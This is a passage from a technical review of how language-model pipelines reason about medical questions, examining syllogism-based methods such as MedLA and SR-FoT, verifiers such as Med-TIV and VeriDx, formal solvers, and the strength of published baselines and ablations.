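The sequential cases don't fit that conclusion. They also require reasoning about a patient, yet the models scored about as well on them as the chief physician. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference is in how the questions present the facts. A sequential case gives them in stages and asks about one decision at a time, whereas a vignette gives them all at once, along with irrelevant details. If they are right, the models' difficulty was in picking out the relevant facts, which is closer to extracting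 premises than to drawing conclusions from them.

The numbers are too small to show whether doctors do better than the models. The chief physician beat Grok-4 by five vignettes, but even in the most favourable case, an exact test puts the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 6%. The attending physician did no better on the vignettes than the models, so the comparison depends heavily on one very good doctor.

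### What training on guidelines fixed

The studies so far don't show what happens when a model is given both the correct rule and the patient's data. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* tests this directly. Researchers at Heidelberg University and Google DeepMind used scoring systems from intensive care, treating the scoring rules as major premises and how the patient's measurements compare with each threshold as minor premises. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points for how badly it is failing and adds them up. SAPS-II combines measurements such as heart rate and blood sodium with age and other details, then converts the total into a probability of dying in hospital.

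The researchers gave some models the full rules and one worked example in the prompt. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.3% on bare syllogisms, on 15,000 worked cases. They checked the results in two ways. Derivation correctness is whether a step follows by the rule from the model's own previous step, even if that previous step was wrong. Value correctness is whether the result matches the patient's real data.

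| Measure (% correct) | Llama 3.1 8B, rules in prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, rules in prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of SOFA total | 54 | 80 | 100 |
| Derivation of SAPS-II total | 53 | 22 | 100 |
| Value of SOFA total, first day | 11 | 44 | 98 |
| Value of SOFA total, next day | 12 | 22 | 20 |

Even with the correct rules in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, got fewer than half of the first-day SOFA totals right. Some of its errors may be due to formatting, because the program that extracted the scores from the text could miss an unusual layout. The comparison is also uneven, because one model had 15,000 examples and the others had only one. It still shows that a small model can learn to apply a fixed set of rules almost perfectly.

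Predicting sepsis a day ahead remained hard, as the last row shows. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, so the system has to forecast the next day's measurements. Fine-tuning barely helped with that. Even with a dedicated forecasting model attached, the system reached an F1 score of only 0.31 (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). XGBoost, a standard statistical method that doesn't use guideline rules, scored between 0.30 and 0.33. The first day's data probably don't contain enough information to do much better.

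### When the rules and facts are both correct

In a pipeline that uses a strong current model, the final deduction from a short list of correct premises should seldom be the weak point. The best models of 2025 already judged bare syllogisms almost without error. But judging a conclusion is easier than producing one, and both inference errors and doubts about premises add up across a logic tree.

Correct premises give much less assurance about the answers of a small backbone model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, misjudged about a third of simple syllogisms. Fine-tuning can solve this problem for a fixed set of rules, and so can passing the deduction to an ordinary program, as MedDEx does. A program needs no training examples for tasks such as adding up a SOFA score.

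Correct premises can also be incomplete, and better deduction won't fix that. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* includes a case in which every medical fact in a model's reasoning was right but the answer was wrong. The model chose fluorometholone, a steroid, without comparing it with ketotifen, the correct option, which has fewer side effects. The reasoning left out the premise that a safer drug would be enough, so a reader who checked only the written premises would have found no error.

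## Checking premises and steps before the answer is given

A pipeline can check its argument before it gives an answer, but each part of the argument needs a different kind of check. A checker needs medical knowledge, ideally a current guideline, to tell whether a rule is true. It needs the patient's record to tell whether a patient fact is right, and only the argument itself to tell whether the conclusion follows. A perfect logic checker or a perfect record checker would therefore approve the argument with the false metformin cut-off of 60. All three checks can also miss an unstated premise, such as the rule against giving the rubella vaccine in pregnancy.

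### A model that rates its own premises

MedLA's credibility agent is prompted to check whether each major premise is correct and relevant, whether each minor premise is factual and applicable, and whether the conclusion follows. But it returns only one rating per syllogism and is told not to add commentary, so a low rating doesn't show whether the major premise, the minor premise or the inference needs fixing.

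The credibility agent also can't easily check patient facts, because the prompt that Ma and colleagues print includes the syllogisms but not the question they came from. If an earlier agent miscopied an eGFR of 52 as 25, the credibility agent would receive only the 25, which is a plausible value.

The credibility agent checks the rules from memory, and it runs on the same backbone model that wrote them. If the model usually gives 30 as the cut-off and wrote 60 by chance, a second call will probably catch the error, but if it learned 60 in training, the second call will probably approve it. The models that Jullien and colleagues tested mostly repeated their errors, which suggests that many errors are learned in training. However, the models usually recognised correct medical statements. Judging a written rule may therefore be easier than recalling one, so self-rating should catch some errors.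 Accuracy did fall when Ma and colleagues removed the credibility agent.

MedLA weakens the check further by locking nodes rated high or medium before the discussion. A false rule that sounds plausible will tend to get at least a medium rating. The discussion then concentrates on other nodes, so an agent that knows the right cut-off may never get to correct the wrong one.

### What agreement shows

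The discussion prompt shows an agent its own answer and reasoning along with the other agents' opinions. The agent has to name the correct option before it lists factual and logical errors in the others' reasoning. Any error it finds therefore can't affect the answer it has just given, though it could matter in a later round.

Ma and colleagues' convergence proof, in which numerical conclusions move toward a fixed group average, is about whether the agents stop revising, not whether they end up right. Suppose three agents disagree about the eGFR below which metformin is contraindicated. One correctly says 30 and the other two say 60. In each round, every agent moves halfway to the average:

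| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 300 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 45 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 50 | 18.75 |

The moves cancel out, as the proof requires, and the variance falls by 94% in two rounds. But the group is converging on 50, which is wrong. For a patient with an eGFR of 42, agent 1 correctly allows metformin at first, but by round 2 it has joined the others in ruling the drug out.

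If agents 2 and 3 had instead learned from agent 1, the average would have dropped toward 30. The proof rules out this kind of improvement by assuming a fixed average. It also assumes that an agent whose conclusion already equals the average needs no correction, even if the agent reached that conclusion from a false rule. The mathematics does not include the true cut-off. The proof also does not guarantee agreement, because revisions can stop while the agents still differ.

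A real discussion might do better than this, since one agent could point out a fact that leads the others to change their answers. But when all the agents run on one model, their agreement is weak evidence that a rule is true, because they may all share a mistake the model learned.

### Checking steps against medical texts

A checker that can look things up may catch a false rule that the model learned in training. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning by comparing it with passages retrieved from medical sources. According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), the second model assigns probabilities to a plus sign and a minus sign at the end of each step, and the step passes if the plus sign gets at least 50%. Like MedLA's rating, this score shows which step is doubtful but not what is wrong with it.

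Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* that Med-PRM retrieves a fixed set of documents before it starts. Their verifier, Med-TIV, can search while it is checking. It reads the question and a complete piece of reasoning, then queries an index of about 24 million passages from research abstracts and medical textbooks. Each query returns three passages, and Med-TIV can send more queries before it decides whether the reasoning contains an error.

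Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier by reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples per round. Each example had one label marking the reasoning as correct or incorrect. The verifier received a reward when its verdict matched the label and its output was in the right format. They kept only examples that the verifier got right on some attempts and wrong on others, because it learns nothing from examples it always gets right or always gets wrong.

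A separate model writes up to 32 answers to a question, the verifier Med-TIV discards those it marks as faulty, and a vote among the remaining answers determines the final one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedQA.

| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Plain majority vote | Vote after Med-TIV's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
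| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

A verifier should be compared with the plain vote, since voting helps even without a verifier. Med-TIV added 8.9 points for the weakest model but only 0.7 for the strongest, which is about nine questions. With Qwen2.5-7B writing the answers, Med-PRM reached 70.0%, 3.6 points more than the plain vote. On the harder MedXpertQA, Med-TIV raised the same model from 12.2% to 16.0%. A verifier can only choose among the answers it receives, so it can't help when all 32 are wrong.

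Most of the gain came from training, and search contributed little. In a separate comparison, adding search to the trained verifier raised MedQA accuracy from 69.6% to 70.5% with one model and from 76.1% to 77.1% with another. Search might matter more for rare diseases or new treatments, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their index may lack recent findings and regional guidelines.

The worked example for Med-TIV shows both a strength and a weakness of this kind of check. A man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The question asks how the drug responsible fights cancer. The reasoning being checked attributes the symptoms to taxanes, a group of chemotherapy drugs, and chooses the option that describes their mechanism. Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as the usual treatment for this cancer, searches for its side effects, and correctly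 rejects the reasoning. The correct answer is that cisplatin cross-links DNA.

The verifier's own argument contains a false premise, though. It rejects another option, the generation of free radicals, partly because these are "not commonly associated with ototoxicity" (damage to hearing). Free radicals are thought to be a main cause of the hearing loss from cisplatin. The option is still wrong, because the question is about how the drug fights cancer. Since training rewards only the verdict, a verifier that correctly rejects an argument for a false reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real error.

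When a task has fixed rules, training can reward individual steps. *Beyond Outcome Verification*, a 2026 paper, applies this to judging the risk of bias in medical studies. The criteria for this task are set by guidelines and are more definite than those for most diagnostic steps, and an ordinary program can check each decision. Models trained this way reached F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for the final outcome.

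### When the reference is the wrong one

An outside reference helps only if it bears on the claim under review. Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN-DDx*, used a series of checks to select reasoning for training other models. In one of them, a model extracts symptoms from a hospital admission note, and a program compares its list with the symptoms that WikiDoc, an online medical encyclopedia, gives for the patient's confirmed disease:

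score = (p · ℓ + n) / 2n

Here p is the extracted list and ℓ is the encyclopedia's list. Both lists code a symptom as 1 if present, −1 if absent and 0 if not mentioned or variable, and n is the number of symptoms with a nonzero code in ℓ. An extraction passes if it scores at least 0.60.

Suppose the encyclopedia lists four symptoms as present, but the patient's note says that two of them are present and two are absent. An accurate extraction scores (0 + 4)/8 = 0.5 and fails. An extraction that wrongly lists the two absent symptoms as present scores 1. Checking a minor premise requires the patient's record, but this program compares the premise with a description of the typical patient. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that accurate readings of unusual cases score lower.

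Models trained on the selected reasoning predicted diagnosis codes better than models trained on the same cases without reasoning, on a measure that gives rare codes equal weight. But the checks made no measurable difference when clinicians rated explanations for 42 admissions without knowing which had been checked. Higher scores were also not associated with better-supported explanations.

### Looking for missing premises

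*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) starts from what a diagnosis requires rather than from what the model wrote. Its profile for each disease lists the typical picture, findings for and against the disease, similar diseases, information to collect, essential tests, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. A model that proposes pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, has to address the imaging evidence and other causes of breathlessness.

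A language model compares the case with the profile and marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. As in Ver-Clin, an unrecorded finding counts as unresolved. VeriDx can then add a disease to the list of candidates, request a test or delay the diagnosis. It can remove a candidate only if there is explicit evidence against it.

Cao and Chen built the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed them. The test used 188 difficult hospital cases in which evidence arrives in three stages. The table shows average scores without and with VeriDx. Higher scores are better.

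| Model | Revising diagnoses as evidence arrives | Choosing tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.32 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.70 |

Part of the gain in choosing tests is expected, because VeriDx adds tests that guidelines recommend and the score depends on covering the required tests. The improvement in the final diagnosis is smaller but more meaningful. However, the simulation reveals a result only if the model ordered the test, so a model with VeriDx gets more evidence. Although ordering the right test is part of diagnosis, the improvement in diagnosis doesn't show that a model with VeriDx reasons better from the same facts.

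The profiles seem to matter. GPT-5.5's final-diagnosis score was 0.62 without them and 0.71 with automatically extracted ones. Using profiles written by specialists instead raised the score only to 0.72.

VeriDx still depends on a language model to extract the claims and decide whether each requirement is met, and a model also grades the results. If the language model misreads a contradiction early on, the mistake can carry through to the end. When a disease has no profile, the system may have the model write one from memory, and it can then end up checking the model's reasoning against a false rule. Cao and Chen tested the system only on respiratory cases.

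### Checking only when the model is unsure

A system could save work by looking up information only for doubtful answers. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking LLM Verification* (August 2026). A model first writes reasoning about all the options without choosing one. Using only that reasoning, it then judges each option separately as true, false or unknown. If it judges any option unknown, the system retrieves definitions for that option from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and the model judges all the options again.

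The first round of judging tests only whether a conclusion follows from the written reasoning. The prompt tells the model to treat that reasoning as complete knowledge and not to use outside medical knowledge, so by design this round does not reject reasoning because it contains a false rule.

On 1,000 questions from the MedReason dataset, GPT-5.5 labelled 92.0% of the options correctly after the first round and 96.2% after the second. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 91.1% to 93.4%. On MedQA, GPT-5.5 labelled 97.4% correctly after the first round, and the second round added one percentage point. These percentages count options rather than questions, and labelling every option false would score about 75%.

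The explanation that the definitions produced these gains doesn't fit the numbers. DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" for only 14 of the 3,996 MedReason options. Those 14 options belong to at most 14 questions, which have at most 56 options between them. But a gain of 2.3 points means that about 92 more options were correct after the second round. Either that round also changed answers to questions where the model had never answered "unknown", or some of the counts are wrong.

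A difference between the prompts could also explain the gain. In the first round, the model is given one option at a time. The printed prompt for the second round lists all the options and states that exactly one is correct, which is a strong hint. When Ranjan and colleagues tested a second round without the definitions, GPT-5.5 corrected only one of 400 options. That favours their explanation, but the test covered just 100 questions, which would contain only about ten "unknown" answers at the usual rate.

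Even if the second round works as described, most errors never trigger it. After the first round, GPT-5.5 had about 320 options wrong or unresolved, and only 95 of them were marked unknown. The other 70% or so were wrong but not marked unknown. For DeepSeek-R1, this share was about 96%.

The definitions are also of limited use. One question asked which X-ray view best shows a perforated bowel, and for the option "left lateral" the search returned a dental term for a gap between the teeth. GPT-5.5 identified the mismatch and disregarded the term. Some of the remaining errors were on treatment questions, which can't be answered from definitions alone. The definition of metformin, for example, gives the drug's class but not the eGFR at which doctors should stop it.

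### What a formal solver certifies

An ordinary program can check with certainty whether a conclusion follows, once someone has translated the argument into logic. A solver such as Z3 works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. To test an argument, the system gives it the premises along with the denial of the conclusion:

eGFR(a) < 30 → Contraindicated(a), eGFR(a) = 25, ¬Contraindicated(a)

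The premises and the negation of the conclusion can't all be true, so the conclusion follows from the premises. But the solver gives the same result if the cut-off is 60 and the patient's eGFR is 45, because it checks only that the argument is valid. To be sound, the argument also needs true premises, which the solver doesn't check.

The translation can also go wrong. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, had DeepSeek-V3.1 turn 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors into logical rules. These drugs treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. An author with medical training checked 565 of the rules against the original text and found 80.1% correct. The most common error, found in 63 cases, was a missing condition. For example, a recommendation might appear under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes",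 but the rule would not specify that the patient has diabetes. In 23 cases the rule had the wrong drug. Another 14 had distorted conditions, such as a missing exclusion or a reversed "less than" sign.

Suppose a guideline recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, but the translation leaves out the diabetes requirement. A woman with type 1 diabetes and kidney disease then meets the rule. The solver certifies the recommendation, although in people with type 1 diabetes these drugs raise the risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The fact about her kidneys is true and the inference is valid, so only comparing the rule with the guideline would reveal the error.

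Ver-Clin has a partial safeguard against lost conditions. According to *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, Ver-Clin keeps a condition that doesn't fit its formal vocabulary as a separate statement instead of forcing it into a broader one. This helps only if the system notices the condition.

Rules with exceptions need a different kind of solver. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses Clingo, the program that Gupta and colleagues used for the NICE guidelines. Clingo computes sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules at once, and adding a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. It can only apply exceptions that someone has written into the rules.

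Solvers are more useful for finding rules that contradict each other. One guideline may recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor to protect the kidneys, while another advises against it in low blood pressure. The conflict affects only patients with both problems, so it is easy to miss when reading either guideline alone. Xie and Du found 2,442 pairs of rules that conflict in this way, and only 37 that give opposite advice for exactly the same patients. Their system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5, even without correcting the translations. The comparison somewhat favours their system, because they built the test set from its output and then had experts review it.

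Contradictions also undermine the test for validity. If the premises can't all be true together, they still can't be when the denial of a conclusion is added, so any conclusion passes the test. Xie and Du cite two guidelines from 2023 that contradict each other on giving empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, to patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. A pipeline that used both as premises for such a patient could get certificates for both prescribing and withholding the drug, so it should first check that the premises are consistent. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) goes further by using a logic that confines a contradiction to the conclusions it affects. In the paper's medical example, the method can mark a claim about whether aspirin is safe for the heart as disputed and still draw conclusions from the other premises.

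## Whether explicit premises raise accuracy

Writing out and checking premises does not necessarily help a model answer more questions correctly. MedLA scores higher than its backbone model in its developers' published comparisons, but an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt on the same backbone has matched it in other comparisons. The syllogisms themselves also seem to account for only a small part of MedLA's gain.

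### MedLA's reported gains

Ma and colleagues ran MedLA on Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the same model used alone, both with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Model alone | Chain-of-thought | MedLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.3 | 54.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Med (medical questions from a general exam set) | 67.7 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| BioASQ (yes-or-no questions about biomedical research) | 68.7 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
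| MedDDx-Basic | 43.4 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 36.8 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 30.6 | 32.2 | 41.7 |
| MedDDx average | 36.9 | 38.5 | 44.3 |

On MedQA, the method raises accuracy by 6.3 points over the model alone, or about 80 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions. On MedDDx, the gain grows with difficulty and reaches 11.1 points on the Expert tier. With a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on that tier rises by 10.1 points, from 41.8% to 51.9%.

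MedLA also raised the accuracy of two much larger models from DeepSeek on a random sample of 60 MedXpertQA questions. DeepSeek trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1, to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy rose from 21.3% to 36.0%, or about nine more correct answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 25.6%, or about six more.

### How strong the baselines were

Ma and colleagues took the scores for Llama alone and with chain-of-thought from the paper on KGARevion, the system whose developers built MedDDx. The prompts and the code that extracts the chosen option from the model's reply may therefore differ from those used for MedLA, and such differences can affect scores more than the pipeline does.

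In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. The model scored 64.7%, two points above MedLA and almost ten above the chain-of-thought score that MedLA's developers used for comparison. A two-point difference is too small to show that the simple prompt is better. But if one call to the model can match MedLA's team of agents, the 6.3-point gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to the premises.

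Ren and colleagues measured the lowest score for the same model, 51.8%, on a version of MedQA with five answer options instead of four. Published scores for Llama 3.1 8B without a pipeline therefore range from 52% to 65%, a spread about twice MedLA's gain. In Ren and colleagues' evaluation, Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 78.1%. That is 26 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a difference about four times MedLA's gain.

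The majority-vote baseline is also doubtful. Voting usually helps a little, as it did in the tests of the verifier Med-TIV. But in the main comparison with MedLA, voting scored 46.8% on MedQA, nearly ten points below a single answer from the same model. Ma and colleagues report 54.8% for voting in a later table without explaining the difference. Even the higher figure is below the single answer, so beating this baseline is weak evidence that a method improves accuracy.

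The DeepSeek-R1 result has a similar problem. R1's score without MedLA, 21.3%, is lower than the 23.0% that Ren and colleagues measured on MedXpertQA for AlphaMed-8B, a medical model with roughly one-eightieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The sample may have been unlucky, since a score on 60 questions can easily be off by ten points. Something in the baseline prompt may also have lowered R1's score. Either way, the rise to 36.0% with MedLA is weak evidence that premises help a reasoning model.

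### What the logic tree adds

An ablation can help show which part of MedLA produces the gain. Ma and colleagues removed three parts and measured accuracy each time, again with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | MedQA | MedDDx-Basic | MedDDx-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MedLA | 62.6 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| Without revision rounds | 58.4 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Without credibility ratings | 57.3 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Without the logic tree (chain-of-thought only) | 56.1 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
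| Majority vote | 54.8 | 37.5 | 30.2 |

This table can be read in two ways. The removals may be cumulative, with each row lacking everything removed in the rows above it. In that case, the logic tree adds 1.2 points on MedQA, 3.1 on MedDDx-Basic and 2.3 on MedDDx-Expert, or about 15, 8 and 11 questions, and the revision rounds add more than the tree on all three tests, including 4.2 points on MedQA.

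If each row instead shows the full system with one part removed, then removing the tree lowers accuracy by 6.5 points on MedQA and 6.8 on MedDDx-Expert, which would make the tree the most valuable part of MedLA.

The cumulative reading is more likely because the table's caption calls the ablation "step-wise", the row without the tree has only chain-of-thought left, and the text describes the loss from removing the credibility ratings as "additional". But some figures in the text fit neither reading. The text gives the loss from removing revision as 2.2 points on MedQA, where the table shows 4.2, and the loss from removing the tree as 4.5.

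Even if the ablation removed parts cumulatively, the order of removal affects how much credit each part receives. The agents revise their trees by discussing nodes with low credibility ratings, so removing revision first credits it with any benefit of discussing a syllogism instead of a free-form paragraph. The ablation doesn't include a version that keeps the revision rounds and ratings but lets the agents reason in free-form text, which would be needed to separate the effect of revision from that of the syllogism.

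Some of MedLA's largest gains came on MedDDx, whose sample questions involve no patient. The samples from MMLU-Med and BioASQ do not involve one either. They ask which structure collects urine and whether losartan, a blood pressure drug, can reduce brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease. Gains on such questions could have come from comparing the options one at a time or from making more attempts, but not from applying a medical rule to a patient's facts.

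### Cost and a fairer comparison

MedLA, which uses 17 sub-agents, took 3,657 seconds to answer BioASQ's 618 questions when Ma and colleagues timed it, or about six seconds per question. MedAgents took 2,793 seconds, and majority voting took 1,853, or about three seconds per question. Once trained, KGARevion took 1,821 seconds, about half MedLA's time. Ma and colleagues call MedLA's time manageable and point out that KGARevion needs more than 10,000 seconds of training, but that training is done only once.

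Extra computing can raise accuracy whatever the model writes. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for medical second opinions, warns against automatically crediting a method's structure for a better score when the method also uses more calls, tokens or rounds of critique. On MedDDx-Expert, MedLA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 41.7%, almost exactly what the 70-billion-parameter model scored alone. The computing needed for a call grows roughly with the number of parameters, so if each of MedLA's 17 sub-agents makes one call of similar length, MedLA with the small model uses about twice as much computing as one call to the large model.

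A compute-matched test would give three systems the same backbone, the same questions and the same total number of tokens:

- a majority vote over many free-form chains of thought;
- a team of agents that reason in free-form text but rate and revise their reasoning as MedLA's agents do;
- the same team, writing major premises, minor premises and conclusions.

Comparing the two teams' accuracy would show how much the premises add, and comparing the free-form team with the vote would show how much the discussion adds.

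Such a test would need about 8,000 questions, more than six times as many as the MedQA test set contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 points at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that exactly one team is right on 15% of the questions. Researchers should also choose questions about patients, and use the same prompt style and answer-reading code for every system.

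A developer can use premises to make an answer readable and another method to improve its accuracy. *HypothesisMed* (2026) describes a system that separates these two tasks. It chooses a final answer by combining several answers, and reports in a structured format how reliable the final answer seems.

### SR-FoT on general questions

SR-FoT, the five-stage pipeline that builds a single syllogism, offers a somewhat cleaner comparison, though not on medical questions. Wan and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5-32B, which newer models have long since surpassed. The table shows each method's percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models, and its number of model calls per question.

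| Method | Calls | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 83.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| SR-FoT | 5 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| Chain-of-thought, vote of ten | 10 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| SR-FoT, vote of ten | 50 | 90.8 | 94.3 | 87.5 |

SR-FoT scored higher than a single chain of thought for every model on every dataset, by 1.5 points on average. It also did better than a vote of ten chains of thought, which makes twice as many calls, in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and did worse in three. These results are better evidence for syllogisms than any of MedLA's. However, the calls vary in length, so counting tokens instead of calls might change the comparison.

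One of the scores that Wan and colleagues report for SR-FoT must be wrong. For DeepSeek-V2 on ScienceQA, they report 91.8% overall, but 91.4% on questions for grades 1 to 6 and 89.9% on questions for grades 7 to 12. An overall score can't be higher than the scores for both groups. The chain-of-thought results imply that about 58% of the questions are for the lower grades. If the two group scores are right, SR-FoT's overall score would be about 90.8%, which is 2.2 points above chain-of-thought instead of 3.2.

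The error matters because the stage ablations use the same model and dataset. The table shows the reported overall scores next to overall scores recalculated from the grade scores in the same way.

| Version | Reported (%) | Recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SR-FoT | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| No explanation of the question | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| No major premise | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Minor premise stated without first asking a question | 89.4 | 89.4 |
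| No minor premise | 87.7 or 89.8 | 87.7 |
| Premises and answer in a single response | 89.8 or 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 88.6 | 88.6 |

Two rows each have two reported scores because Wan and colleagues swap the scores between two tables. The recalculated scores rely on the only one of those tables that gives scores by grade, so if its labels are reversed, the recalculated scores for these rows should be swapped too.

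Removing the major premise, the general rule, lowers the score by only about one point. When the model writes both premises and the answer in a single response, the recalculated score is either 0.4 points above ordinary chain-of-thought or 0.9 points below it, depending on which label is right. Laying the reasoning out as a syllogism therefore seems to improve accuracy little by itself. More of SR-FoT's gain probably comes from splitting the work into separate calls and limiting the information given to the model in each. MedLA's medical agents, by contrast, write a whole tree in one call.

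Wan and colleagues had people check the reasoning for rigor, and the reviewers passed 135 of 150 SR-FoT cases and 122 of 150 chain-of-thought cases. Eight of the 13 additional passes came from BoolQ, where the reviewers probably accepted some of SR-FoT's false premises, perhaps because its tidier layout made false steps easier to accept. They were stricter with chain-of-thought, faulting ten of its 50 BoolQ cases, about the number expected from its 20.6% error rate. On the other two datasets combined, they passed 87 of 100 SR-FoT cases and 82 of 100 chain-of-thought cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

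### Step-by-step reasoning on clinical text

Writing out premises is one form of written reasoning, which doesn't always help models with medical records. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once when told to give only the final answer and once when told to work step by step.

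The step-by-step prompt lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models and raised those of the other 13 by 0.1 to 2.2 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 44.2 to 42.1. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model used as a backbone for MedLA, gained 0.4 points.

Stronger models tended to lose less accuracy. Wu and colleagues report an almost perfectly linear relationship between a model's ability and the effect of the prompt, but they fitted the line to groups of models, which hides a lot of variation among individual models. For example, Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on was in the strongest fifth and still lost 6.6 points. The much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was in the middle fifth and had the largest gain.

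Much of this work differs from answering a clinical question. In some tasks, a model has to find every drug or event in a note along with its details, and others compare the wording of a summary with a reference text. Long reasoning may help little with such tasks and can lead to replies in the wrong format. The results are therefore more relevant to how well a pipeline extracts patient facts, and they don't show that chain-of-thought makes diagnosis worse.

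Wu and colleagues found errors that also occur in premise extraction. They used OpenAI's o3 to grade the reasoning of four models on three hospital tasks, and a clinical expert checked a sample of the grades. o3 flagged claims unsupported by the record or medical knowledge in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Me-LLaMA 70B, a model with extra medical training, left out important facts in 87.8% of its responses. The expert also saw that models sometimes treated a patient's past illness as a current one. Numbers and abbreviations for laboratory tests were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

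One finding supports writing down the patient's facts. The step-by-step prompt did less harm when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record, and listing minor premises would lead a model to mention more of them. But this is only a correlation, and it could arise because short, clear records are easier both to cover fully and to interpret correctly.

Losses were larger when the reasoning was longer. For each of four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the responses by length and compared the two prompts on the same cases. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% for the shortest reasoning to 15% for the longest. Comparing the same cases helps separate the effect of length from that of case difficulty, though extra steps may still do the most harm in hard cases.

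### Free-form and structured prompts compared

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, who found a gap between models' knowledge and their reasoning, also compared styles of prompt directly in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). They gave models part of a clinical trial report and a statement about the trial, and asked whether the report supported or contradicted the statement.

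The study used five prompts. With one, the model gave only an answer, and with another it used an ordinary chain of thought. With a self-critique prompt, it drafted an answer, criticised it and revised it. With a prompt called ReAct, it alternated between thoughts, checks of the text and observations. The fifth prompt, called quasi-symbolic, was the closest to a syllogism. The model named the conditions and quantities in the text, wrote the statement and report in logical notation, and reasoned from that notation to an answer.

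The table gives the F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It includes two other datasets that have no reported score for the direct prompt. One contains sentences from hospital notes, and the other is about whether a patient is eligible for a trial.

| Prompt | Trial reports | Hospital notes | Trial eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.643 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.692 |
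| ReAct | 0.798 | 0.758 | 0.642 |
| Self-critique | 0.780 | 0.789 | 0.632 |
| Quasi-symbolic | 0.759 | 0.799 | 0.690 |

Writing out the reasoning helped a lot on the trial reports, unlike in most of the clinical text tests. The quasi-symbolic prompt, which adds logical structure, scored about four points lower than chain-of-thought on the trial reports and about the same on the other two datasets. Even on questions that required multi-step arithmetic, where formal notation should help most, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.767 with the quasi-symbolic prompt and 0.810 with chain-of-thought.

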